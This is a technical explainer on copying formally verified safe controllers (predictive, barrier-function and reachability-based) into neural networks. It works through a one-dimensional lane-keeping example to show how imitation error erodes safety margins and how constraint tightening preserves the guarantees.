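# Copying verified safe controllers into neural networks: which reachability guarantees survive and where they are lost

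## What a verified controller guarantees, and why it is copied into a network

A feedback controller is a rule that reads the state of a physical system and picks the next action, such as the torque for a motor or the feed rate of a chemical reactor. For some controllers, engineers can prove from a mathematical model that no disturbance within a stated bound will drive the system into a dangerous state. Such controllers are often too slow or too large for the on-board computer, so engineers train a neural network to reproduce their actions and install the network instead. The proof covers only the original controller. How much of it still holds for the network depends on how much copying error the proof allows and on what engineers can show about the network itself.

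Control engineers call the physical system the plant. A model of the plant gives the next state as x⁺ = f(x, u, w), where x is the current state, u is the action and w is the disturbance. The disturbance includes wind, friction, modelling error and anything else that moves the plant and that the controller does not choose. A safety proof needs a bound on w, because no controller can withstand unlimited disturbances. The safe set contains the states the designer is willing to accept. Once a controller π supplies the action, the plant and controller together form a single map from one state to the next, which *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) calls the closed-loop map. Safety is a property of this combined map, so a controller can be called safe or unsafe only with respect to a particular plant.

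### One plant, two safe controllers

A plant with a single number for its state is enough to show most of what can go wrong:

x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1 and safe set |x| ≤ 1.

The state might be a vehicle's offset from the middle of its lane. Without control (u = 0), the offset grows by a fifth at every step, and a steady push of 0.1 moves the vehicle from the centre of the lane out of the safe set in seven steps.

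Either of two simple controllers prevents this. Both are verified, and we call them teachers because a network will later be trained to imitate them. Teacher A applies u = −0.9x, so the closed loop is x⁺ = 0.3x + w. From anywhere in the safe set, the next state is at most 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 from the centre. Teacher B corrects less strongly, with u = −0.3x, so the closed loop is x⁺ = 0.9x + w. The next state is then at most 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 from the centre, which is exactly the edge of the safe set.

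So under both teachers, a safe state leads to another safe state for any disturbance within the bound. The same argument applies at every later step, so checking a single step is enough to guarantee safety for all time. A set of states with this property is called robustly invariant.

*The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions* (2026) distinguishes this property, which concerns a system whose dynamics are already fixed, from controlled invariance, which only requires that suitable actions exist. In the definition in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025), each state in the set must have one action that works against all disturbances, because the controller must act before it can observe the disturbance. In the example, an action keeps the next state safe exactly when it lies between −0.9 − 1.2x and 0.9 − 1.2x. At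 the edge x = 1, this range is −2.1 to −0.3. Teacher A picks −0.9, which is well inside the range, and Teacher B picks −0.3, the weakest correction that still works. A control envelope is a rule that returns the whole range for each state, whereas a teacher returns one action.

### Reachable sets, forwards and backwards

The reachable set contains every state the system can get to from a set of starting states under any allowed disturbance. If the vehicle may start anywhere in the safe set, teacher A keeps its offset to at most 0.4 after one step and 0.22 after two, and the bound continues to shrink towards 0.143. Under teacher B, the bound stays at 1. *Automaton-based Implicit Controlled Invariant Set Computation for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2021) shows that the states whose entire reachable set lies inside the safe set make up the largest robustly invariant set within it.

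The computation can also work backwards from the unsafe states. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) treats safety as a game in which the controller steers away from these states and the disturbance steers towards them. The disturbance has the advantage of responding to the controller's choice at each instant. Real disturbances such as wind don't respond this way, but a guarantee has to cover every possible disturbance, including one that happens to be the worst for the control chosen. The backward reachable tube is the set of states from which the disturbance can force the system into an unsafe state at some moment within the time horizon, whatever the controller does. The paper distinguishes it from the backward reachable set, which counts only arrivals at the very end of the horizon. The tube is the one to use for safety because it also covers collisions before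 the end.

In the example as it stands the tube adds nothing to the unsafe states themselves, because the controller can always push back hard enough. Suppose instead that the steering could supply no more than |u| ≤ 0.2. From x = 0.95, full correction against the worst push gives 1.14 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.04, so that state is already lost. The tube for one step begins just above 0.917, for two steps just above 0.847, and as the horizon lengthens its boundary creeps down to 0.5. A vehicle at 0.6 looks comfortable, yet a persistent push forces it out in nine steps, and no controller with that steering can prevent it. No copy of a controller can do better than this either. (From here on the steering has no such limit.)

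### What a certificate covers

A certificate is a proof, or the mathematical object that carries the proof, that a plant model under a given controller stays safe when it starts in a given set of states and disturbances stay within a given bound. It holds only for that combination.

A verified controller may have little slack. Under Teacher B, a state at the edge with the worst push moves to exactly 1. The next state becomes 1.05 if the plant's growth factor is 1.25 instead of 1.2, or if the disturbance reaches 0.15. It is also 1.05 if a network copies the teacher with a constant outward error of 0.05, so that its correction at the edge is −0.25 instead of −0.3. If that error and the push both persist, the state moves on to 1.095 and drifts towards 1.5, so an imitation error half the size of the disturbance ends up widening the range of possible states by half.

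Most methods for carrying a guarantee over to a network rely on these faults having the same effect. The imitation error e, the difference between the student's and the teacher's actions in the same state, enters the plant in the same place as the disturbance w: x⁺ = 1.2x + u + (e + w). Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) state the general version in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*. If the imitation error never exceeds ε, its effect on the next state never exceeds Lε, where L is a Lipschitz constant of the plant, a bound on how much the next state changes per unit change of the action. In the example, L = 1. If the teacher is proved safe against disturbances up to Lε larger than w can be, the student is therefore also safe.

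Teacher A has such a reserve. Its closed loop stays in the safe set for a total disturbance of up to 0.7, since 0.3 + 0.7 = 1. The real disturbance accounts for 0.1 of that, which leaves an error margin of 0.6. The error margin is the largest imitation error under which the teacher's proof still holds.

| | Teacher A | Teacher B |
|---|---|---|
| Action | u = −0.9x | u = −0.3x |
| Closed loop | x⁺ = 0.3x + w | x⁺ = 0.9x + w |
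| Largest next offset from inside the safe set | 0.4 | 1 |
| Error margin | 0.6 | 0 |

Changing a controller normally voids its certificate, unless the proof covers a whole set of controllers. An error margin defines such a set. Teacher A's proof, for example, applies to every controller whose action stays within 0.6 of −0.9x throughout the safe set. Teacher B is one of these controllers. It can be seen as a copy of A whose error, 0.6|x|, uses up the whole margin at the edge of the safe set and leaves none for a copy of B.

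A designer may well prefer Teacher B because it uses a third of the effort. In state x it can absorb an error of 0.9(1 − |x|), which falls from 0.9 at the centre to zero at the edge, and a margin valid everywhere must be the smallest of these values. Both teachers keep the same set invariant, so that property alone does not distinguish them.

### Why engineers copy a controller that already works

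Controllers are usually copied into networks to save computing time. A model predictive controller solves an optimisation problem over the next several steps, applies the first action and starts again. In *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (Benazet, Ricca and colleagues, 2025), a power tool's microcontroller had to produce a new torque command every millisecond. On a desktop processor, the optimiser took 115.9 milliseconds on average and 326 at worst. A network trained on its solutions took 0.24 milliseconds on the same processor, although its slowest evaluation took 1.64 milliseconds and also exceeded the one-millisecond limit. Alsmeier and colleagues report a reduction from 20.73 to 0.59 milliseconds for a simulated chemical reactor. That reactor needs a new action only every half minute, so the saving matters more for using cheaper hardware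 than for meeting the deadline.

One alternative is to compute the actions in advance and store them, which saves time when the controller runs but can take too much memory. For linear plants with quadratic costs, the optimal law divides the state space into regions with a simple formula in each, but Alsmeier and colleagues point out that the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of constraints. Nonlinear plants have no such exact formula. A table over a grid of states also grows exponentially, in this case with the number of dimensions. With 101 points per axis, as in the lecture notes of Lee (2026), *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, a grid has 10,201 points in two dimensions and more than a trillion in six.

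In *Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment*, Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2023) compressed controllers that are correct by construction, but stored as very large tables, into neural networks. As an example of table size, they mention a score table for aircraft collision avoidance that filled hundreds of gigabytes. Compression reduced the memory needed for the deployed controller by a factor of about 7,000 on average. They state that the network alone loses the correctness guarantee. To restore it, they compare the network with the table in every state and deploy the network with a small list of exceptions, the states where its action is invalid.

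The copying itself is ordinary regression. Ghezzi (2025), in *Imitation Learning from Nonlinear MPC*, sets out the plain version, known as behavioural cloning. The developer collects states x₁, …, x_N, asks the teacher for its action π_T(xᵢ) in each, and adjusts the weights θ of the student network π_θ to make the average squared difference small:

(1/N) Σᵢ ‖π_θ(xᵢ) − π_T(xᵢ)‖².

This formula does not include the plant, the disturbance or the safe set. It penalises an error of 0.05 equally at the centre of the lane, where teacher B can easily absorb it, and at the edge, where teacher B cannot. Ghezzi therefore treats verification as a separate task after training.

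### Three claims about a student

A developer with a trained student might claim any of the following:

- The student matches the teacher on the data.
- The student stays within the error margin in every state of the safe set.
- The student and the plant together never leave the safe set.

A student that stays within the margin everywhere gives a safe closed loop, provided that the teacher's proof is sound and its model and disturbance bound fit the real plant. A student can also be safe without staying within the margin. For example, a student of teacher A that learned u = −2x would overcorrect badly, with an error of 1.1 at the edge against a margin of 0.6, yet its closed loop x⁺ = −0.8x + w never gets further than 0.9 from the centre. Only an analysis of the network together with the plant will show that such a student is safe.

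Matching the data implies neither of the other two. One reason is that the student can be wrong between the data points. Suppose a student agrees perfectly with teacher A at the 21 states −1, −0.9, …, 1 but outputs +0.1 in a narrow band around 0.95. Its training error is zero, but at x = 0.95 its action is off by 0.955, far beyond the margin, and the next state is 1.24 even without a disturbance. Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that their own training assumption has this limitation. Accuracy on the samples implies nothing about the states in between without a bound on how fast teacher and student can vary and a guarantee on how densely the samples lie. Majumdar and colleagues avoid this problem with their tables only because their list of states is finite and they check all of it.

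A small average error is also not enough to preserve a guarantee. In the impact wrench study, the mean torque error was 0.093 per cent of the output range. Benazet and colleagues still simulated 35,000 trajectories under the network's control rather than rely on single-step accuracy. In about 2 per cent of them, the network's error reached at least 2 per cent of the range at some point.

How much such errors matter depends on the teacher. Suppose regression on teacher B returns u = −0.28x instead of −0.3x. Over states spread evenly across the safe set, this student explains 99.6 per cent of the variance in the teacher's actions. However, its closed loop is x⁺ = 0.92x + w, which can move a state from the edge of the safe set, at x = 1, to 1.02, outside it. The same error in copying teacher A would raise the largest next offset from 0.4 to 0.42, still well inside the set.

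*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (Cao and Borrelli, 2026) reports that, in a simulated racing car, networks lost the safety of the controller they copied. The expert driver broke the limits on position or heading in 31 of 120 test episodes. A safety filter, which replaced risky actions with the nearest ones it could certify, reduced that to zero. Networks that cloned the filtered expert broke the limits in 24 of 360 episodes. The evidence that the filtered expert was safe comes from these tests, not from an invariance proof for the car, but this does not affect the conclusion that "safe labels alone do not give a safe policy". For lasting safety, Cao and Borrelli require that the car start inside the invariant set, that it take a safe action in every state it visits, and that the model be valid. A finite set of demonstrations guarantees none of these conditions,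 particularly since small errors can lead the student into states the demonstrations never covered.

More test drives do not turn a match on data into a proof either. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) classes the search for failing runs as falsification, which is good at finding faults but offers weaker guarantees than verification. When the student with u = −0.28x steers and each push is drawn independently and uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1, the vehicle's offset has a standard deviation of about 0.15. The edge of the safe set is almost seven standard deviations away, so test drives under those conditions would practically never record a failure. But a steady crosswind of 0.1, which the disturbance bound allows, takes the same vehicle from the centre of the lane out of the safe set in twenty steps.

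## Choosing a predictive controller that tolerates copying errors

Teacher A had an error margin of 0.6 only because its gain happened to be high. Model predictive controllers are natural candidates for copying because they take a long time to compute, but they may have no margin at all. They search for the sequence of actions that minimizes an objective while respecting the limits, and that sequence often keeps the system right at a limit, where the smallest outward error violates it. Köhler, Soloperto and colleagues (2019), in *A computationally efficient robust model predictive control framework for uncertain nonlinear systems*, point out that an ordinary predictive controller with hard state limits can have arbitrarily little robustness, or none. The designer therefore has to build the margin into the teacher before copying it.

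### Predict, optimise, apply, repeat

At each time step the controller measures the state x₀. It then uses the plant model to predict where a candidate sequence of actions u₀, …, u_{N−1} would take the plant over the next N steps, the horizon. An optimiser adjusts the sequence to minimise

Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ, uᵢ) + V_f(x_N), subject to xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ), xᵢ ∈ X, uᵢ ∈ U and x_N ∈ X_f.

The stage cost ℓ penalizes both control effort and distance from the target. X is the safe set, and U is the set of available actions. The terminal cost V_f and the terminal set X_f account for what happens after the horizon. The controller applies only the first action, u₀, then replans from the next measured state. Its predictions leave out the disturbance, but replanning from each new measurement corrects for the disturbance's effects.

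The teacher to be copied is the map from the measured state to that first action. This map usually has no simple formula, but the optimiser can evaluate it in any state where the problem has a solution.

### Making sure a plan always exists

Respecting the limits within the horizon does not ensure that a plan will exist one step later. Suppose steering in the lane example is limited to |u| ≤ 0.2 and the planner allows for a steady outward push of 0.1. From x = 0.8, full correction leads to 0.86 and then 0.93, so a two-step planner finds an acceptable plan. One step later, full correction from 0.86 leads to 0.93 and then 1.02, so the optimiser finds no solution. Under that push, no allowed steering could have kept the vehicle within the limits from 0.8, but the two-step horizon was too short to show this.

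A terminal set prevents this. Every plan must end in this set, where a simple known control law keeps the plant safe indefinitely. In the example, the law u = −0.4x does this for |x| ≤ 0.5, because it uses at most 0.2 of steering and the next offset is at most 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5. Under the steady push, no plan from 0.8 ends in that set, so the optimiser immediately reports that starting point as infeasible.

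A controller is recursively feasible if having a valid plan at one step guarantees a valid plan at the next, and so at every later step. In *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Margellos and Cannon (2026) use the standard argument for a plant that follows its model exactly. A new plan is formed by removing the first action of the current plan, which the controller has just applied, and appending one action from the terminal law. This plan may not be optimal, but it is valid because the remaining part of the old plan already respected the limits and ended in the terminal set, where the terminal law keeps the plant. If the terminal law also reduces the terminal cost by at least the stage cost at every step, the same plan shows that the optimal cost keeps falling and the plant settles at its target.

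Feasibility matters for the student too, even though it solves no optimisation problem. *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) explains why. The imitation error is the difference between the student's action and the teacher's, and the teacher has an action only where its problem has a solution. If the student steers the plant into a state without a feasible plan, the imitation error is undefined and the proof no longer applies.

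### Imitation error as a disturbance

The shifting argument breaks down when the student takes over, because the plant no longer arrives exactly where the plan put it. Write κ(x) for the teacher's action and e for the imitation error, with ‖e‖ ≤ ε. The Lipschitz constant that bounds the effect of this error on the next state is now called L_u. Planning over several steps takes a second constant, L, which bounds how much the next state changes per unit change of the current state. In the lane example L_u = 1 and L = 1.2. Under the student the plant follows

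x⁺ = f(x, κ(x) + e) = f(x, κ(x)) + d, with ‖d‖ ≤ L_u·ε.

If the real disturbance contributes at most w̄, a proof that the teacher is safe against every disturbance up to L_u·ε + w̄ already covers every run of the student. The copying error can depend on the state in any way, because the proof covers every sequence of disturbances within that bound. The same argument applies if the student is a polynomial or a lookup table instead of a network.

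Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues built an early version of this scheme for neural networks in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (2018). They checked the error bound statistically, whereas Alsmeier and colleagues derive it from Lipschitz constants and dense training data.

In *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator*, Nubert, Köhler and colleagues (2019) first fix the total disturbance the controller must tolerate. They subtract an allowance for mismatch between the model and the robot, and the remainder is the allowance for the network's error. On their robot arm, they observed a mismatch of at most 0.06 and designed for 0.1. They measure the network's error by how far it shifts the next state, so an error in the action that barely moves the arm uses little of the allowance.

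### Tightening the limits

A teacher is robust because its optimisation problem imposes stricter limits than the real ones. Yu et al. and Alsmeier et al. shrink the set of permitted actions by ε, so that the plant can still carry out the teacher's action plus the error. The n-th predicted state must keep a distance rₙ from the edge of the safe set, and rₙ grows with n.

The shifting argument shows how large rₙ has to be. After one action by the student, the plant is up to L_u·ε away from the planned state. If the rest of the old plan runs from there, the gap can grow by a factor L at each step, and after i further steps it is at most Lⁱ·L_u·ε. The state that was i + 1 steps ahead in the old plan is i steps ahead in the new one. It had a clearance of rᵢ₊₁ and now needs only rᵢ. The difference must therefore be at least Lⁱ·L_u·ε, and adding up these differences gives

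rₙ = (1 + L + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)·L_u·ε = (Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1)·L_u·ε.

The end of the plan needs its own reserve. Alsmeier and colleagues require plans to end in the inner of two nested sets, and they use a terminal law that takes every state in the outer set into the inner one in a single step. In the lane example with ten steps and ε = 0.01, an error made now shifts the end of the old plan by at most 1.2⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.05. If the inner set is |x| ≤ 0.15, the outer set is |x| ≤ 0.5 and the terminal law is u = −0.9x, the shifted end is at most about 0.20 from zero, which is still in the outer set. One step of the terminal law then brings it to within about 0.06 of zero, back in the inner set.

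Here is the clearance for the lane example, counting only the imitation error:

| Steps ahead | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05, with feedback (factor 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 0.26 | 0.07 |

An error of 0.05 is harmless one step ahead, but ten steps ahead it requires a clearance of 1.30. This is more than the distance from the centre of the lane to its edge, so no state satisfies the tightened limit and the teacher has no plan from any starting state. With an error of 0.01, the tightened limit ten steps ahead is |x| ≤ 0.74.

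The real disturbance adds to the same sum and makes matters worse. Even with a perfect student, w̄ = 0.1 brings the clearance to 0.99 after six steps and above 1 after seven. A steady push also carried the uncontrolled vehicle out of the lane in seven steps. The two results match because the formula assumes that nothing counteracts the deviation.

### Feedback inside the prediction

In reality the controller will measure the deviation and react to it, so the shifted plan can add −0.9 times the current deviation to each old action. The deviation then shrinks by a factor of 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3 per step instead of growing by 1.2, and the clearance never exceeds ε/(1 − 0.3), which is about 0.07 for ε = 0.05. With the real disturbance included, the bound is 0.15/0.7, or about 0.21, at any horizon. The clearance would fill the whole safe set and leave the planner no freedom at ε = 0.6, which is teacher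 A's error margin.

These corrections use up to 0.9 × 0.21 ≈ 0.19 of additional steering, so if the actuator has a limit, the planner must leave that much unused.

For nonlinear plants, Köhler and colleagues require a feedback law and a measure of distance under which two nearby trajectories get closer by a factor ρ < 1 at every step. The size s of the region around the plan that may contain the true state then follows s⁺ = ρs + w̄, where w̄ now bounds the total disturbance in that measure. Setting ρ = L recovers the formula without feedback. The feedback law need not run on the plant, because their scheme uses it only to prove that the old plan can be adapted. The optimiser uses ρ and a few other constants. Köhler and colleagues also let the disturbance bound vary with the state and the action, so that the planner avoids regions where the model is poor.

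Alsmeier and colleagues, whose design has no feedback law, caution that adding one would not by itself make deviations shrink. The designer has to prove that they shrink for the particular plant.

Over a long horizon, copying may be possible only with this proof. Hertneck and colleagues planned 180 steps ahead for a chemical reactor and, with feedback in the prediction, could allow an imitation error of 0.0051. They report that an older design based on Lipschitz constants alone would have allowed at most 10⁻⁴¹. The lane example shows how such small tolerances arise. Since 1.2 to the power of 180 is about 10¹⁴, a 180-step plan without feedback would tolerate an error of roughly 10⁻¹⁵. No training procedure can be expected to reach that accuracy throughout the safe set.

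### How large a margin to ask for

A larger margin makes the student easier to train and certify. Alsmeier and colleagues set ε at 0.05 for their simulated reactor, a tenth of the action's range, although the largest error they later saw in closed loop was below 0.001. They needed most of the margin for certification, because their proof has to account for how much the teacher and network could vary between training points. With this margin, the proof needed 6.4 million training points. Because the plant has four state variables, halving the usable margin would have required about sixteen times as many.

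The margin requires stricter limits on the teacher. The last column below, calculated from the published constants, shows how much the permitted range of states shrinks at the last step with a tightened state limit.

| Design | Horizon (steps) | Margin ε, share of action range | Reduction in permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, two-state benchmark | 5 | 0.0065% | 0.02% |
| Hertneck and colleagues, reactor | 180 | 0.26% | 27% |
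| Alsmeier and colleagues, reactor | 10 | 10% | 25% |
| Alsmeier and colleagues, drone | 30 | 5% | 31% (altitude), 37% (speed) |

The Alsmeier reactor can tolerate a margin of 10 per cent because its action has little influence within one step (L_u is only 0.05). The drone has the same L_u, but its plan is three times as long. Alsmeier and colleagues describe the tightening as already substantial at 30 steps, and they chose that horizon as a compromise between foresight and caution.

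At the other extreme, Yu and colleagues used a margin of only 0.00026. This barely shrank the teacher's feasible set, with only 95 points becoming infeasible on a grid of starting states spaced 0.01 apart. But the small margin made the student hard to train. Training took six million samples and a network with eight hidden layers, and even then the error stayed within the margin for the whole run in only about 91 per cent of the test runs.

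With actuator limits, the loss of starting states is easy to calculate. When steering was limited to |u| ≤ 0.2, the recoverable states were |x| ≤ 0.5. A teacher that reserves ε of the steering for the student's error may command at most 0.2 − ε, and the error can cancel another ε, so the recoverable set shrinks to |x| ≤ 0.5 − 10ε. The bound is 0.4 for ε = 0.01, and only the exact centre remains for ε = 0.05. Limiting the network's output to ±0.2 recovers half of this loss. The limiter never increases the student's error, because the teacher's action already lies within those bounds. The teacher may therefore use the full steering range, and the set reaches 0.5 − 5ε.

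*Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator, Linear and Robust Model Predictive Control* (Fici, Wahby and colleagues, 2026) simulates a two-wheeled balancing robot from 5,000 starting states. An ordinary predictive controller and one tightened against input disturbances both recovered from the same 58.48 per cent of them. This comparison could not reveal a loss of feasible starts from tightening, because both controllers could exceed their state limits in exchange for a penalty in the objective, so the optimiser would not reject a start for violating a tightened state limit. The disturbance was also small, at 0.075 volts against an actuator limit of 2.2. Limits that the planner may exceed do not guarantee that the state stays inside them, so the result is little evidence of how many feasible starts a certified margin would remove.

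Designers can reduce constraint tightening without giving up the guarantee. *Computationally efficient robust MPC using optimized constraint tightening* (2022) presents a convex optimisation, solved before deployment, that minimises the tightening to enlarge the set of states from which the controller works. Wang and colleagues avoid tightening against imitation error. An online step corrects the student's plan to respect the limits, and they bound how much worse the corrected plan is than the optimal one, as measured by the controller's objective.

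The designer must choose ε before knowing how accurate the student will be. If training falls short, more data or a larger network may help. If not, raising ε requires a new teacher and recomputing all the demonstrations. Hertneck and colleagues needed roughly 500 hours on a four-core computer for one pass through design, sampling, training and validation, on a plant with two state variables. It is therefore sensible to train a rough student first and base ε on its error, as Alsmeier and colleagues did for the drone. Their trial network was off by up to 1.99 newtons on its training points, and they set ε to 3.

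### What the student inherits

If the error never exceeds the margin, the plant's states and actions stay within the original limits at every step, as they would under the teacher. The teacher's problem also remains solvable in every state the student reaches, so the set of feasible starting states is robustly invariant under the student too.

The stability guarantee that carries over is input-to-state stability. It bounds the distance from the target by the sum of two terms. The first depends on the starting state and fades with time. The second grows with the size of the disturbance, which now includes the imitation error. A student of teacher A, for example, ends up within (0.1 + ε)/0.7 of the centre of the lane, but need not settle at the centre even without wind. Yu and colleagues obtain exact convergence by switching from the network to the terminal law once the state enters the terminal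 set. The network must first bring the state there, and this requirement, not the state limits, is why their margin is so small. They add that the switch may jolt the system.

The neural network does not inherit the teacher's optimality, but the safety argument does not depend on it. The shifting argument works with any feasible plan, so the teacher can be a solver that stops early, as long as its plans respect the tightened limits. This helps in practice because solvers for nonlinear plants rarely guarantee an optimal plan.

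All of this depends on correct constants. Yu and colleagues estimated L and L_u numerically, as did Alsmeier and colleagues for their reactor. A maximum taken over sampled states can miss the state where the plant reacts most strongly, and if the true L is larger than the estimate, the clearances are too small. A disturbance bound based on measurements has the same weakness. For the robot arm, Nubert and colleagues set this bound by adding a tolerance to the largest mismatch they had seen.

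The proof also assumes that the controller knows the state exactly, unless the designer includes measurement error in the disturbance. On the real arm, the network's commands sometimes exceeded the acceleration limits. Nubert and colleagues attribute this mainly to strong measurement noise, which the design had not allowed for, combined with a high feedback gain.

Finally, the error bound must hold in every state the plant visits. The proof proceeds step by step, so a single larger error can put the plant in a state where the teacher has no plan, after which nothing is guaranteed. Nubert and colleagues met their criterion at about 90 per cent of sampled points, which they considered too few for a high-probability guarantee on whole trajectories. However, exceeding the margin does not always lead to a violation. Yu and colleagues simulated 500,000 runs of their student and saw no limit broken,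 even though roughly one test run in eleven had exceeded the margin at some step.

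## Choosing a teacher built from barrier functions or Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Barrier functions and Hamilton–Jacobi reachability both give each state a number that is positive where the state is safe, and neither needs the multi-step plan that a predictive controller uses. With a barrier function, the designer proposes a formula for this number and checks an inequality on its rate of change. Adding a term to the inequality creates an error margin. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the number and finds the largest set of states that a controller can keep safe. The resulting controller often has no margin at the edge of that set and jumps between extreme actions.

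### Barrier functions

Barrier functions usually appear in continuous time, where ẋ = f(x, u, w) is the rate at which the state changes. Let h be a smooth function that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. It is a control barrier function if every safe state has an available action that achieves

ḣ ≥ −αh

for every allowed disturbance, where ḣ is the rate of change of h and α is a positive constant. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. Close to the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all, so the plant never leaves the safe set.

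For example, if a vehicle's sideways speed is the control, ẋ = u, and h = 1 − x is its distance from the right-hand edge of the lane, the inequality becomes u ≤ α(1 − x). With α = 2, a teacher that applies u = 2(1 − x) approaches the edge more and more slowly and never crosses it. A student with a constant error of 0.1 applies u = 2(1 − x) + 0.1 and settles at x = 1.05, outside the lane.

In general, suppose the imitation error is at most ε and each unit of error changes ḣ by at most d. The student then achieves only

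ḣ ≥ −αh − dε.

The right-hand side is zero at h = −dε/α, so the student keeps the larger set h ≥ −dε/α invariant, provided the teacher also satisfies its inequality in the added strip. With α = 2, d = 1 and ε = 0.1, this lower bound on h is −0.05, where the vehicle came to rest.

To restore the original set, the designer requires more of the teacher:

ḣ ≥ −αh + dε.

Even if the student's error now cancels the whole extra term, the student still satisfies the original inequality. In the example, the teacher becomes u = 2(1 − x) − 0.1 = 2(0.95 − x). It stops at 0.95, and the student with the worst error stops at 1. The extra term has the same effect as shrinking the safe set by dε/α, much like constraint tightening in a predictive controller, but the reserve stays at 0.05 no matter how long the vehicle drives, because the inequality concerns only the current state. At the edge, the teacher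 must now move the plant inwards at a rate of dε instead of just holding it there. If the actuators are too weak for that, the designer needs a different h or a more accurate student.

Without the extra term, a typical barrier controller has no slack when it intervenes. It filters the actions of an ordinary controller, replacing any that would violate the inequality with the nearest action that satisfies it. That nearest action lies exactly at the limit the inequality allows.

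### A student that steers from camera images

Cosner, Yue and Ames (2022), in *End-to-End Imitation Learning with Safety Guarantees using Control Barrier Functions*, extend this argument to a student that receives camera images while its teacher knows the exact state. Their teacher is a filter with a stronger inequality:

ḣ ≥ −αh + φ‖s‖² + a + b‖u‖.

Here s is the sensitivity of ḣ to the action, and φ, a and b are positive constants. The term with φ creates a reserve against errors in the action. The terms with a and b cover the gap between the plant's current state and the nearest state in the training data. The student and its data must meet three conditions:

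- Every point on the edge of the safe set lies within a distance r₁ of a training state.
- In the training states, the student's action differs from the teacher's by at most M.
- Within a distance r₂ of the edge, the student's action changes by at most K per unit change of the state, with the camera included.

Near the edge, the student's action differs from the teacher's action in the nearest training state by at most E = K(r₁ + r₂) + M. This difference lowers ḣ by at most ‖s‖E, and the reserve raises it by φ‖s‖². The net loss is therefore at most E²/(4φ) for any s, though Cosner and colleagues use the looser bound E²/(2φ). If φ, a and b are large enough, the student keeps the set h ≥ −E²/(2φα) invariant, so halving E cuts the overshoot bound to a quarter.

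A system is input-to-state safe if a set somewhat larger than the original safe set stays invariant under errors up to a given size, and the enlargement shrinks to zero as the errors do. The original set isn't guaranteed to stay invariant, so the designer must choose the barrier function h to leave a margin between that set and the states that are actually dangerous.

The conditions require training data only along the edge of the set, since a trajectory has to cross the edge to leave. The student may behave quite differently from its teacher in the interior, as it did in the simulations.

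In both simulations, the student was an image network with about 3.4 million parameters. For an inverted pendulum, it took an image and the angular velocity and output a torque. The safe set allowed angles up to 45 degrees, and the training states were spaced 0.01 apart along the set's boundary. Over one-second runs from a grid of safe starting states, h never fell below 0.028. For a car on a track, the student received only the driver's view and set the speed and turning rate. The lowest value of h in three-second runs was 0.030.

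Neither system left its safe set, but the theorem doesn't certify these students. Cosner and colleagues say that their constants for the car are probably much smaller than the theorem requires. For the pendulum, they scaled a and b by r₁ alone, while the theorem uses r₁ + r₂. They also concede that finding exact Lipschitz constants, including K, may be impractical for a large network that takes camera images as input.

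### From a barrier to a value function

A designer who cannot guess a suitable h can compute one. Let g(x) be the signed distance to the unsafe set, negative inside it. The value function V(x) is the smallest value of g along the trajectory starting from x, within the time horizon, under the best control and the worst disturbance. The states with V ≤ 0 form the backward reachable tube.

The computation starts at the end of the horizon and works backwards. In discrete time, with k steps left,

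V₀(x) = g(x), and V_k(x) = min{ g(x), max_u min_w V_{k−1}(f(x, u, w)) }.

In the lane example with steering limited to |u| ≤ 0.2 and g(x) = 1 − |x|, a vehicle at x = 0.9 has a clearance of 0.1. With full correction against the worst push, it moves to 0.98 after one step, so V₁ = 0.02, and to 1.076 after two, so V₂ = −0.076. Against that push, it can stay in its lane for one more step, but not two. Over longer horizons, the edge of the safe states moves in to 0.5, as before.

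In continuous time the recursion becomes a partial differential equation, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation. The best action maximises ∇V·f(x, u, w) against the worst w. In many robots and vehicles, the rate of change of the state depends linearly on the action. The quantity to maximise is then linear in each actuator's setting, so its maximum lies at one of that actuator's limits, and the sign of a coefficient determines which one. Under this rule, known as bang-bang control, the action jumps from one limit to the other where the coefficient changes sign, and the states where this happens form a switching surface.

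### The edge leaves no margin

Bansal and colleagues note that a controller that starts exactly on the edge of the tube and acts optimally will "barely" miss the unsafe set. In the lane, full steering from x = 0.5 against the worst push gives 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5, so the vehicle stays where it is. If the student steers 0.01 too weakly once, the vehicle reaches 0.51. The excess over 0.5 then grows by a factor of 1.2 per step, and under a steady push the vehicle leaves the lane 22 steps later, even if the steering is perfect from then on.

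The cause is the actuator limit. With unlimited steering, a teacher in the middle of the safe range at x = 1 had a margin of 0.9 on either side.

A smaller set restores some margin. From x = 0.4, full steering leads to at most 0.38, so the student can be off by 0.02 and still keep the vehicle within 0.4. In general, the designer finds such a set by adding the imitation error to the disturbance and recomputing the value function. In the lane example, this moves the edge of the set to 0.5 − 5ε, as it did for the predictive controller.

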